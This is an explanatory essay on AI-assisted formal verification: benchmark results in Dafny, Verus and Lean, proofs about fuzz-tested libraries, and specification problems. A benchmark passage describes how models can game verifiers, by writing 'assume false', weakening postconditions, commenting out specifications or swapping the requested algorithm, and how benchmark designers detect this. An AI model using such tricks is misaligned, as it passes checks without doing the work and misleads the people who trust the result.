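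Dodds's experience fits this argument. Over 60% of his Lean code consisted of definitions, and changes to basic ones caused much of the agent's trouble. The low scores of Rango and Tactician also fit the argument. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute them to a lack of public examples in the framework SynVer uses, which suggests that a prover that does well on one kind of proof may do poorly on another, even in the same proof assistant.

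The computer scientist Bogdan Vasilescu raises another objection in The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026): people can't always specify what it means for code to be correct. This limits what anyone can prove about software, but it doesn't show that a system trained on mathematics would be bad at proofs once a specification exists.

The start-up Axiom Math claims that skill in proving mathematics carries over to code. Its system achieved a perfect score in the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics exam for university students. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, has also reported that the system proved 187 of the 189 problems in *Verina* (2025), a set of programming challenges in Lean. The newsletter notes that the company had not officially published the figure. Menlo Ventures, an investor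 in Axiom, says the model had no training on code.

If these claims are true, a system can learn to prove facts about small programs by practising on mathematics. That would be strong evidence that program proofs don't need an entirely separate skill. But the problems are independent exercises in the language the system already used for mathematics, so they don't test whether it can handle a large program whose definitions keep changing.

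A model's success rate can depend heavily on the programming language. After training on Dafny, Ma and colleagues' model solved 92.4% of a set of short programming tasks in Dafny but scored only 36.6% on a version of the set for Verus, which was not included in the training. It had scored 17.2% on the Verus version before the training, so some of the skill carried over.

The Fermat proof is the best evidence that models can handle definitions on a very large scale. It is more than five times as large as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, and the agents had to define many concepts that Mathlib lacked. But they were following a published proof, and the theorem did not change. A company verifying its booking system usually has no such text, and its requirements may change during the work. Buzzard also reports on Xena that the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib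 on a 96-core machine. Developers who change their software every week would need proofs they can recheck much faster.

People also have to check more of the definitions when a theorem is about software. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. A badly chosen definition elsewhere in the 13 million lines might make the proof harder to complete, but it couldn't lead Lean to accept a false version of the theorem. In a theorem about a booking system, the definitions of a booking and of the programming language are part of the statement. If either is wrong, a valid proof may not apply to the real system.

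It isn't clear that the Fermat proof shows skill transferring from mathematics to software. Anthropic describes the model as general-purpose, and the agents used a tool made for programming. Dodds had suggested in 2025 that Claude Code was good at proofs because of its abilities in planning and software engineering as well as mathematics. If he is right, some of the skill transferred from software to mathematics.

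## How well models do on benchmark problems

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks for verified code may give the model finished code with its specification, the specification alone, or only a prose description. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which of these the model received.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. *DafnyBench* (2024), on which Bakšys and colleagues tested ATLAS, is a set of 782 Dafny programs with their annotations removed. Gemini 3.1 Pro restored enough annotations to verify 68.5% of the programs in a single attempt. In *AxDafny* (2026), Breen, Letson and colleagues ran the same model in a repair loop with up to 20 attempts, and it verified 92.7%. Some published scores also count a task as solved if any of several models solved it.

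A benchmark also has to prevent cheating, because a model can get a file accepted without proving anything. It can write `assume false` in Dafny, from which every statement follows, or replace a postcondition with `true`. Bursuc and colleagues search for such tricks and block changes to the specification. They also worried that a model might comment out part of the specification by opening a comment in one blank and closing it in a later one, but none did. In *Vero* (2026), Ye, Lou and colleagues copy the model's answers into a fresh version of each Lean project and reject proofs that rely on untrusted axioms. They also check whether the model has used a Lean feature that runs other code in place of the definition a theorem is about, because the program that runs may then differ from the one that was proved correct.

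### The vericoding benchmark

The vericoding benchmark of September 2025 contains 12,504 formal specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues took them from programming exercises, earlier verification benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and used language models to translate many of them from one language to another. They removed those that failed to compile or failed quality checks, and used the remaining 10,868 in their experiments. For most tasks, each model had five attempts.

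| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

People usually quote the figures in the first row. The second row shows the results a user with one model would have got. All nine models are from 2025, so both rows are out of date.

The three rates don't show how much harder one language is than another, because the tasks differ. The Lean figure leaves out 4,006 tasks that exist only in Lean and have weaker specifications. Counting them would raise the figure to about 36%. It includes 603 tasks that use a new feature for writing Hoare triples, of which the models together solved only 7.6%. Without those, it would be about 33%. The order of the languages can also change with the tasks. On 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, the nine models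 together solved 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

A task may become easier or harder when it is translated into another verification language. Dafny's integers are unbounded, while Verus programs usually use fixed-size integers, so the proof must also show that no result overflows. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *AlgoVeri* that one language's version of a problem may require only that the program never access an array out of bounds, while another's requires full functional correctness.

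Bursuc and colleagues also tested whether a prose description helps a model that already has the formal specification. On tasks from Verina, adding the prose changed the share solved by at least one model from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. They found no statistically significant improvement.

Claude 3 Opus scored about 68% on DafnyBench in 2024. In a later test, the best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 89%, and at least one model solved 96% of the problems. The claim that success rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year therefore compares one model with the combined results of several. *DafnyPro* (2026) reports 86.2% with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after fixing 70 programs in the benchmark that didn't compile. Breen and colleagues reached the newest of these scores, 92.7%, in June 2026. They describe it as 6.5 percentage points above the best earlier result,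 by which they mean DafnyPro's, but it is 3.5 points above Claude Opus 4.1's.

Scores on DafnyBench are therefore close to the maximum, but it tests only whether a system can write annotations. Breen and colleagues also tested their system on 250 programming-contest problems with Dafny specifications, where it had to write the code as well. It solved 56.4% of them overall and 28% of the 50 hardest. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of the 250 in a single attempt.

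### The same algorithms in three languages

AlgoVeri, which Zhao and colleagues released in February 2026, removes the main obstacle to comparing languages. For each of its 77 textbook algorithms, experts wrote equivalent specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The algorithms are also harder than most earlier tasks. Many require proving a property of a whole data structure, such as that a tree stays balanced after an insertion.

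A verifier may accept a program that uses a different algorithm from the one requested, because two algorithms, such as bubble sort and merge sort, can satisfy the same specification. Zhao and colleagues therefore had a language model check whether each accepted program used the requested algorithm. Each cell in the table gives the share of programs that the verifier accepted, followed by the share that also passed this check.

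| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds of repair | 49.4% / 42.9% | 14.3% / 11.7% | 23.4% / 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 55.8% / 40.3% | 26.0% / 24.7% | 9.1% / 7.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of 15 rounds | 44.2% / 28.6% | 13.0% / 10.4% | 26.0% / 14.3% |

The check rejects programs that cheat, but it also rejects correct programs that are simpler or slower than requested. The rate at which models met the specification without cheating must therefore lie between the two figures.

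Dafny is still clearly the easiest language for these models, so the differences between tasks can't explain all of its lead in the vericoding benchmark. The order of Verus and Lean is less certain. After the check, Gemini 3 Flash solved three times as many problems in Verus as in Lean, GPT-5.3 Codex solved nine in each, and GPT-OSS-120B solved slightly more in Lean. With only 77 problems, a few solutions can reverse the order. Using the same form of specification in all three languages may also have put Lean at a disadvantage, because it ruled out recursive definitions that Lean users would often prefer.

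The models' mistakes differed by language. In Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash corrected its syntax within a few rounds and then worked on the invariants. In Verus, it was still making syntax and type errors after 15 rounds, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model having to follow both Rust's rules and the verifier's. In Lean, it often cited theorems that don't exist. Success on the hardest graph algorithms was close to zero in all three languages.

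### From a description to a proved program

The vericoding benchmark and AlgoVeri both supply the specification. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) measures each stage separately and then all of them together. It contains 1,006 problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces, each with a specification, Rust code and a proof in Verus. The median solution has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof. The table shows how GPT-5.5, the best of ten models on all stages together, did in a single attempt.

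| What the model received | What it had to write | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Code that passes tests | 97.5% |
| Specification | Code that passes tests | 77.4% |
| Prose and specification | Code that passes tests | 84.5% |
| Prose | Specification | 57.2% |
| Specification and code | Proof | 13.8% |
| Prose | Specification, code and proof | 6.8% |

If the model's successes at writing the code, the specification and the proof were independent, it would succeed at all three 7.7% of the time (0.975 × 0.572 × 0.138). The measured rate is close to this.

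In the test by Xie and colleagues, prose helped a model that also had the specification, unlike in the test by Bursuc and colleagues. This is probably because Xie and colleagues counted code that passed tests, while Bursuc and colleagues counted complete proofs. When most failures happen in the proof, better code does little to increase the number of complete proofs. A formal specification also led models to mistakenly copy number types that Verus allows only in specifications into executable code.

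A single attempt understates how well a model can write proofs. On 200 of the problems, GPT-5.5's success with proofs rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten, while ten independent attempts reached only 20.5%. Xie and colleagues used repair only for proofs, so the 6.8% is a poor guide to what a coding agent could do end to end. They built most of the benchmark with such an agent, which used GPT-5.3-Codex, a library of sample proofs and help from experts when it got stuck. They dropped problems that nobody could verify within about 40 minutes, so the hardest ones are missing.

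*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, September 2026) introduced VeriCodeBench, a benchmark with 100 problems in each of C, Java, Rust and Python. The model writes a specification from a prose description, then writes code that a verifier must accept against that specification. An automatic check compares the specification with a hidden list of requirements written by people. A problem counts as solved only if the verifier accepts the code and the specification covers every requirement on the list.

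Four models each made one attempt per problem, without repair. On average, the verifier accepted their code for 71.0% of the problems, but they solved only 44.1%. More than a third of the accepted programs therefore had a specification that failed the check. The true share of inadequate specifications may be lower, because the check gives no credit for clauses it can't interpret.

Claude Sonnet 5 did best. CodeNova, a system by Qian and colleagues, has the model list the requirements, formalise them, and then use the verifier's errors to repair its code. The last column shows how often the verifier accepted CodeNova's code when people wrote the specification.

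| Language | One attempt | With CodeNova | With CodeNova and a supplied specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30% | 31% | 91% |
| Java | 65% | 73% | 100% |
| Rust | 68% | 73% | 100% |
| Python | 76% | 85% | 100% |
| All | 59.8% | 65.5% | 97.8% |

On these problems, the specification was a much greater obstacle than the code or proof. When DeepSeek V3.2 repaired its programs for the C problems, the verifier accepted 60 instead of 34, but the number of problems solved rose only from 8 to 11, because repairing the code can't add a requirement that the specification is missing. More complete specifications can also make the proofs harder. When Kimi K2.7 Code used the list of requirements on the Rust problems, its specifications covered more of what the task required, but the verifier accepted 60 programs instead of 91.

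The best single-attempt result is 68% on VeriCodeBench's Rust tasks and 6.8% on VeriContest, although both benchmarks check Rust code with Verus. The models differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the problems, so no single percentage can describe how well models turn prose into proved programs. VeriCodeBench's Rust tasks involve short operations on numbers and lists, while VeriContest's problems need algorithms such as dynamic programming, whose proofs are often longer than the code.

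### Programs with many functions

Most of these tasks require a single function, while ordinary software consists of many functions that depend on each other. Vero, from August 2026, tests agents on 43 Lean projects adapted from real software, 30 from Python libraries and 13 from Dafny, Verus or Rocq projects. On average, an agent has to write 17 functions and prove 63 specifications, many of which connect several functions. In a bank ledger example, creating an account with an unused number and then reading its balance must return zero. This specification connects the functions for finding an account, creating one and reading its balance.

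The strongest agent completed 27 of the 43 projects (63%). Ten projects remained unsolved, even when the agents received working code and only had to write the proofs. On the hardest projects, the strongest agent didn't prove any specifications.

Vero has no matching set of single functions, so we can't tell from the 63% how far success falls when functions have to work together. The 63% is higher than most of the single-function scores in Lean, but those came from older models with fewer tools. Vero's marking is also much stricter, since a project counts only if the agent proves every specification. An agent with an independent 99% chance of proving each specification would complete an average-sized project only 53% of the time.

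Performance falls most sharply between projects. Ye and colleagues report that failures were concentrated in specifications about properties shared by several modules, the consistency of communication protocols, and mathematical theories specific to the project. The agents needed to build a set of lemmas for the whole project, but they tended to prove one specification at a time. Being free to write the code helped on easier projects because an agent could choose a simpler algorithm, but on harder ones a change to one function often broke proofs elsewhere.

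*P³* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) introduces a similar benchmark made from 108 open-source libraries. One task models the settings of Fabric, a tool for running commands on remote computers. If a user sets an option at low priority and then sets it again at high priority, a lookup must return the high-priority value, so the proof has to cover how two functions behave together. Li and colleagues had models plan the program and proof together before writing either. This method solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two other methods on their own benchmark, Verina and the Lean version of AlgoVeri.

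The next table gives the best published results for the main benchmarks. The vericoding row is for single models.

| Benchmark | Date | Task | Language | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | June 2024 | Annotate finished code | Dafny | 92.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro with AxDafny, June 2026) |
| Vericoding benchmark | September 2025 | Write code and proof | Dafny, Verus, Lean | 67.5%, 30.9%, 17.9% (2025 models) |
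| AlgoVeri | February 2026 | Write code and proof for a named algorithm | Dafny, Verus, Lean | 42.9% (GPT-5.3 Codex), 24.7% (Gemini 3 Flash), 14.3% (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| VeriContest | May 2026 | Write specification, code and proof | Rust with Verus | 6.8% (GPT-5.5, one attempt) |
| Vero | August 2026 | Write code and proofs for a whole project | Lean | 63% (strongest agent) |
| VeriCodeBench | September 2026 | Write specification, code and proof | C, Java, Rust, Python | 65.5% (Claude Sonnet 5 with CodeNova) |

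### Memorised answers, faulty tasks and slow programs

Many of these tasks come from public websites, so a model may have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination. DafnyBench draws on programs from GitHub, and solutions to LeetCode problems are widely available online. GPT-5.5's score fell from 97.5% to 77.4% when it received a formal specification instead of the familiar prose, which would fit with some memorisation. Xie and colleagues instead attribute the drop to models having seen far more problems in prose than in formal languages, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

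Contamination is less of a concern for newly written proofs. Ye and colleagues translated every Vero project into Lean themselves, so no finished Lean proof was available to copy. But for the 13 projects that were already in a formal language, a model may have learned the main ideas from the published originals.

Faulty specifications can raise scores if they are too easy to satisfy, or lower them if they are impossible to satisfy. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful answers from their benchmark. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. In these cases the model met the specification it was given, but the task was not the intended one. The AI company Harmonic reported errors in 10% of Verina's specifications, according to Zhao and colleagues. In Vero, an agent can submit a proof that a specification is impossible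 to satisfy or that the supplied code is wrong. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed, and Ye and colleagues corrected them.

A verified program may also be too slow or use too much memory to be practical. Breen and colleagues translated their verified solutions to the easy and medium contest problems into Python and ran the contests' own tests. Of 127 programs, 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The specifications set no limit on either resource, so the model could choose slow methods that were easy to prove correct. The translation accounted for part of the slowness, because some Dafny data types are slow in Python.

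The tasks are also small. Typical solutions in the vericoding benchmark have fewer than 100 lines, and even Vero gives the agent a fixed set of functions and specifications, whereas the requirements of working software change. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* calls for tests based on such software, with changing code, ambiguous specifications and concurrent programs. The company has announced two projects, Metron and Praxis, to measure how well AI systems reason about code and use that reasoning to harden and upgrade existing software. The announcement contains no scores. Galois also wants benchmark designers to keep their test data private so that models can't learn the answers, but this would prevent outsiders from checking the specifications, which is how Harmonic found the errors in Verina.

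## What has been proved about real software

Benchmark tasks come with a specification, or at least a description written for the purpose. Most working software has neither, but many open-source projects have fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, reported that Claude had proved security properties for 239 of these tests in 123 libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), this kind of work used to take experts years, as it did for seL4, which made it impractical for most projects.

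The study covers verification of existing code, with some repair. It is not program synthesis, because nobody gave Claude a specification and asked for a new program.

### From fuzz test to theorem

The entry point of a fuzz test is a short function that receives some bytes and passes them to the library. For an image library, it might look like this:

```
int test_one_input(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
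    Image *img = decode(data, size);
    if (img != NULL) {
        assert(img->width <= MAX_WIDTH);
        free_image(img);
    }
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls this function over and over with different bytes. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it to make more inputs. A test fails if the program crashes or an assertion is false. Whoever writes the test doesn't have to define what a correctly decoded image looks like.

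The theorems in the study cover every input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the compiled program exits normally on each of these inputs, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

The process was roughly as follows:

1. Take a test from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, as a compiled program for RISC-V, an open processor design.
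2. Express the test's expected outcome as a formal property of that program.
3. Have Claude write a proof in Rocq.
4. Have Rocq's kernel check the proof against the property.
5. If the work exposes a bug, have Claude patch the code and prove the new version.

EconoTimes attributes the second step to Anthropic, while RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* attributes it to Claude. In either case, whoever wrote the fuzz test supplied much of the content by choosing which functions to call and what to assert.

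Hoare's method also works for compiled code, but the program's state consists of the processor's registers, its memory and the address of the next instruction. Arrays are only ranges of addresses, and loops are jumps back to an earlier instruction. A proof has to keep track of details that a programming language normally hides, such as whether two ranges overlap. The advantage is that nobody has to trust the compiler. A proof at this level would have exposed the C compiler's mistranslation of Fiat Cryptography's P-256 code.

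The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). That is about 750,000 lines per entry point and nearly 14 times the length of the Fermat proof. EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. Because the kernel checks the proofs, people have to examine only the property and the models of the processor and of Linux, which are much shorter.

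Anthropic also released specifications for targets that it could not prove. The count of 239 entry points excludes these targets, so it is not a success rate.

### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

RBC-Ukraine puts the number of hidden bugs in the hundreds. Its examples include:

- a counter in decompression code that could fall below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory
- a bug in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory
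- a read outside the permitted range that depends on the order of operations on open files
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files
- a logic error that let a program get around a restriction on loading files.

Fuzzers favour small inputs because they run faster, which probably explains why the bug in the image decoder survived. An invented loop shows how a proof attempt can expose a bug like the one in the counter. Suppose a decompressor writes two bytes at a time into an array `out`, and `left` is the number of bytes still free:

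```
while (left > 0) {
    out[pos]     = a;
    out[pos + 1] = b;
    pos  = pos + 2;
    left = left - 2;
}
```

A natural invariant is that `pos + left` equals the size of the array. The second write is safe only if `pos + 1` is less than the size, so `left` must be at least 2. The loop condition guarantees only that `left` is at least 1. If `left` is 1, the second write lands just past the end of the array. The subtraction then gives −1, which an unsigned 32-bit counter stores as 4,294,967,295, and the loop keeps writing.

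The proof therefore needs another invariant, that `left` is even. Each pass subtracts 2, which keeps `left` even, so the proof only has to show that it is even when the loop starts. If the earlier code guarantees this, the proof is complete. Otherwise, working backwards through that code leads to an input that makes `left` odd. A fuzzer has to find such an input by chance or by gradually altering other inputs, and may never find a rare one.

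After a repair, the theorem applies to the patched program, so people who use the old version gain nothing until the maintainers accept the patch and users install it. Proving that a program never crashes is also a poor guide to whether the patch is good, because a patch that made the image decoder reject every file would satisfy that property. Someone has to run the library's ordinary tests or read the change to check that the library still works.

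### What the no-crash property excludes

Although the property requires little, it excludes some of the worst attacks. An attacker who could run arbitrary instructions could also make the program crash, so the theorems exclude code injection by any input under 64 MB. This is Chlipala's argument about code injection, and it applies here because the model includes the memory that an attacker would overwrite.

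A logic bug can make a database return the wrong row, or a login check let in the wrong person, while the program still exits normally. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since tested ways to find such bugs without formal proofs. One of the flaws it found was in the firmware update process of Caliptra, a security component built into chips. This serious flaw could let Caliptra run unverified firmware without crashing.

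The same tests measured how much it helps to know the rule a program should follow. Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs in four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. With only the source code, it found 11 by reviewing the code and 8 by writing informal correctness proofs. When the researchers also supplied the rule each bug violates, it found 20 by review and all 21 by writing proofs. Supplying the rule made the test easier because it narrowed the search to the right place. Still, the model could recognise about half of these bugs when given the rule but didn't find them from the code alone.

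Each theorem also covers only the functions its fuzz test calls. The study proved fewer than two entry points per library on average, and most libraries have many more functions. An application may call functions that no test uses, or call the same ones in a different order.

The model of the computer adds further limits. The programs use a single thread, so two parts of a program never run at the same time. They are statically linked, meaning each includes all the library code it needs instead of loading some when it starts. The model also assumes that Linux behaves in a particular way and that the amount of memory is fixed.

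The theorem applies only to the exact RISC-V program, and most servers and phones don't have RISC-V processors. Compiling the same source code for another processor produces a different program. The theorem is still good evidence about the source code, because a compiler is unlikely to remove a memory error on one processor and leave it in on another. But it doesn't rule out a compiler bug that affects only the other processor.

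Proofs about compiled code can cover more than one thread. A Rocq proof about xv6, a small operating system for teaching, models eight processor cores whose steps can interleave in any order. It also covers devices, interrupts and loss of power. Its description of the processor comes from RISC-V International, which maintains the design. Here too, the proof doesn't rely on the compiler being correct.

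Anthropic invited others to check the study. According to EconoTimes, the material it is releasing includes proofs for targets whose code Claude didn't change, along with previously unpublished trusted components. Anyone can check these proofs with Rocq. The trusted components need closer attention, because Rocq would accept the proofs even if the model of Linux contained an error, and such an error could make all the theorems that rely on the model inapplicable to real computers.

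### A compression library written with its proof

Lean-zip is an AI-written version of zlib, a compression library found in a vast range of software. The program is in Lean, so code and proof use the same language. In outline, its main theorem is that for every input d,

decompress(compress(d)) = d

Decompression always restores the original data, so two different inputs never have the same compressed form. If compress(d) and compress(e) were equal, decompressing them would give the same result, so d and e would be equal.

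This specification is convenient because it is short. A full description of zlib's file format would take many pages, whereas here each function serves as the specification of the other. But the theorem doesn't require any compression. As in the encryption example, two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The specification can't require every output to be shorter than its input, because there are 256ⁿ inputs of n bytes and fewer shorter byte strings, so some inputs would have to share a compressed form.

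The theorem doesn't guarantee that lean-zip can read files from other programs either, because it covers only the output of lean-zip's own compressor. Developers can test this compatibility by exchanging files with the original zlib. A more serious gap for security is that the theorem doesn't cover what `decompress` does with input that `compress` never produces, such as a damaged file or one that an attacker wrote by hand. Even a file that `compress` produces can be harmful. If d is several gigabytes of zeros, its compressed form is tiny, and the theorem requires `decompress` to recreate every byte, even if that fills the computer's memory.

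In *who watches the watchers*, a developer describes a test of lean-zip that a Claude agent ran over a weekend. It used the fuzzer AFL++ and three tools that detect memory errors and other illegal operations while a program runs. The developer had first removed all theorems, specifications and documentation, so the agent had no indication of which code had a proof. The developer also removed the connections to the original C version of zlib, so that the tests would exercise the Lean code. In over 105 million runs, the agent found:

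- no memory vulnerabilities in the verified Lean code
- a heap buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program relies on
- a denial-of-service flaw, which lets an attacker put a program out of action, in the code that reads archive files. This code had no proof.

The first result is weaker evidence that the proof helped than it seems, because Lean is memory-safe and even Lean code with no theorems should rarely contain memory errors. The flaw in the archive reader, which had no proof, was of a different kind. To find out what the proof contributed, someone would have to fuzz a similar Lean program that has no proof and count the cases where decompression returns the wrong data.

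The overflow was in `lean_alloc_sarray`, a function that reserves memory for arrays of bytes and similar data, and it affected every version of Lean up to that point. The theorem treats such an array as a mathematical object that can't run out of room, and the compiled program depends on the runtime to make memory behave that way. A proof about the compiled program, like those in the study by Anthropic and Theorem, would have had to include the runtime and would have exposed the overflow. But it would be much harder to prove that decompression reverses compression if the proof had to be about the compiled program.

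Leo de Moura, who created Lean, told Ben Lorica in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026) that users can export a proof and check it with other programs, two of which are themselves verified. These programs protect users against invalid proofs, but they wouldn't have caught the flaw in lean-zip, because the proof of its theorem was valid and the flaw was in C code that the theorem doesn't mention.

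### Other ways to connect a proof to running code

#### Writing the machine code directly

One way to avoid a runtime and a compiler is to write machine instructions and prove them correct. The security company zkSecurity describes an attempt to do this with AI agents. The agents use Claude Code to write RISC-V assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, and Lean proofs that the code is correct.

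The code is for zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce short cryptographic evidence that the result is right, so others can check the result without repeating the run. A bug in such a program is unusually hard to diagnose because the public record contains only cryptographic values that look like random numbers. It may be impossible to work out from them what went wrong.

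The approach comes from a 2013 paper that used Rocq as a tool for writing assembly code. The engineer behind the zkSecurity project read it about ten years ago but was put off by the labour of writing the proofs by hand, which agents have since reduced. A correctness proof about assembly code could combine the strong property of lean-zip's theorem, which is about Lean definitions, with the low-level detail of the Anthropic theorems, which require only that a program not crash. But writing in assembly gives up most of what makes software easy to write and change. People may accept that for a few critical routines, but they are unlikely to accept it for a booking system.

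#### Generating code from a proof assistant

Given requirements, another agent carries out all of secure program synthesis without human involvement. Proof assistants don't directly support operations such as reading a file, so the agent first plans how to separate these operations from the parts of the program that only compute. It writes the operations in an ordinary programming language, without proofs. For each of the other parts, it writes a specification, an implementation and a proof in Rocq, then extracts code in the ordinary language from the result.

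The agent's developers had it build an interpreter, a program that imitates a processor, for all 47 instructions of the basic 32-bit RISC-V design. For example, the specification of the `add` instruction requires the destination register to contain the lowest 32 bits of the sum of two other registers. All other registers must stay the same, and the program must move on to the next instruction. Register 0 is an exception because it always contains zero, so adding into it leaves it unchanged.

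If the agent overlooked the exception, it would probably leave it out of both the specification and the code, and the proof would still succeed. An interpreter is one of the easier programs to protect against this mistake because the design has an official description and public tests, which the clinic's booking system lacks.

#### Translating existing code

Engineers can also keep their existing code and translate it into a proof assistant's language. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, runs a project that uses this method to verify cryptographic code written in Rust. Tools translate the Rust into Lean, the specifications come from separate Lean libraries of the relevant mathematics, and AI provers from the companies Harmonic and Logical Intelligence write the proofs. The project has applied this method to parts of Plonky3 and RISC Zero, two systems for producing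 zero-knowledge proofs. These parts include routines for doing arithmetic on special sets of numbers and for checking that an item belongs to a larger collection.

Here the specification doesn't depend on the code or the prover, so a mistake in the Rust code is unlikely to be repeated in the specification. The weak point is the translation from Rust to Lean. If a tool translates a Rust operation incorrectly, Lean will check a theorem about a slightly different program.

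#### Proving a design and then the code

Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that began with a design instead of code. The company develops software for Monad, a blockchain whose computers agree on the order of transactions before running them. This can leave fees unpaid. Suppose an account contains 10 coins and its owner submits two transactions, one that sends all 10 coins away and another that costs 1 coin to run. When the computers accept the transactions, the account has enough coins for either one. By the time the second one runs, the account is empty, so the computers do the work without being paid.

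Monad therefore holds back part of each balance for fees. As an exception, an account can use this reserve, but only if it hasn't delegated control and hasn't recently asked to start or stop delegating it. Rules with exceptions like this are easy to get wrong. Category Labs proved in Rocq that if the computers accept a transaction, its sender will be able to pay at least the fee when it runs.

The theorem was about a mathematical model of the rules. The company later proved that a function in its C++ software is equivalent to the model, which extends the result to real code, and found bugs in the process. If someone changes the C++ code, only the proof of equivalence needs repair, but a change to the rules may also require a new proof of the theorem about fees.

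People wrote the first proof by hand in July 2025, and it took four person-weeks. The company, whose staff know the proof best, wouldn't be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of that work, but it hasn't reported testing this.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Property | Source of the specification | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 open-source libraries | No crash, memory error or failed assertion on inputs under 64 MB | Existing fuzz tests | Rocq; outsiders can check the released proofs |
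| Lean-zip | Decompression reverses compression | Each function specifies the other | Lean; fuzzing by an outside developer |
| RISC-V interpreter | The computing parts meet their specifications | The agent, working from requirements | Rocq |
| Cryptographic code in Rust | Selected routines compute the right results | Separate libraries of mathematics | Lean |
| Monad | Accepted transactions can pay their fees | Category Labs | Rocq, with a proof linking the model to C++ |

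The study by Anthropic and Theorem is by far the largest of these, and its choice of property made that scale possible. "Exits normally" means the same for an image decoder as for an XML reader, so the researchers could apply it to 239 programs without working out what each was for. The round-trip property in lean-zip is much stronger, but it applies only to pairs of functions that undo each other, such as those that save and load a file. For most software, someone has to write a separate specification for each function.

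The RISC-V interpreter is the only case in the table where an AI system wrote the specification, the program and the proof from requirements in ordinary language, so it comes closest to the definition of secure program synthesis.

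## Where specifications come from

Rust programmers get memory safety without writing a specification, but each function in a clinic's booking system needs its own statement of what it should return. The table lists four kinds of property, roughly in order of how much they require of the program and how much work they take to specify.

| Property | What someone has to state | A fault it still allows |
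|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Nothing, because the rule is the same for every program | A failed assertion stops the program |
| Freedom from crashes | Which functions run, on which inputs, with which assertions | `maximum` returns the smallest element |
| Functional correctness | The right results for every permitted input | A permitted result gives away a secret |
| Information-flow security | What is secret, what outsiders can observe, and which disclosures are intended | A result is wrong but gives nothing away |

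Each of the first three properties includes the one before it, provided that "freedom from crashes" is meant as Anthropic and Theorem defined it and the proof of functional correctness covers the program's memory. Information-flow security fits this order less well, because a program that always returns 0 leaks no information and is therefore secure in this sense even if it is useless.

### Why secrecy concerns pairs of runs

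The standard form of information-flow security is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described in 1982. It divides inputs and outputs into public and secret ones, and requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. If a program's public output is f(x, s), where x is the public input and s the secret one, then for all x, s₁ and s₂:

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂)

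Suppose the clinic's system has a function that lists the free appointments on a given day. Its postcondition is that the list contains every free time exactly once, in any order. A hostile author could make the function list the times in ascending order if a certain patient has HIV and in descending order if not. Both orders satisfy the postcondition, but anyone who knows the trick can learn the diagnosis from the order of the list.

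No rule about single runs can exclude the leaking program without also excluding harmless ones. One harmless program always uses ascending order, and another always uses descending order. A rule that accepts both must accept an ascending list when the patient has HIV and a descending list when the patient doesn't. Those are the leaking program's only two behaviors, so the rule accepts it too. Detecting the leak requires comparing two runs with the same calendar and different diagnoses.

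Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys logics for such requirements. A hyperproperty, a term that Clarkson and Schneider coined in 2008, is a property of a set of runs instead of a single run. Ordinary verifiers can check some hyperproperties through self-composition, which puts two copies of the program into one:

```
a := FreeTimes(calendar, records1);
b := FreeTimes(calendar, records2);
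assert a == b;
```

The verifier then has to prove an ordinary assertion for every calendar and every two sets of records. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, Schneider extends the method to a larger class of hyperproperties, including the ones he has seen that express security conditions.

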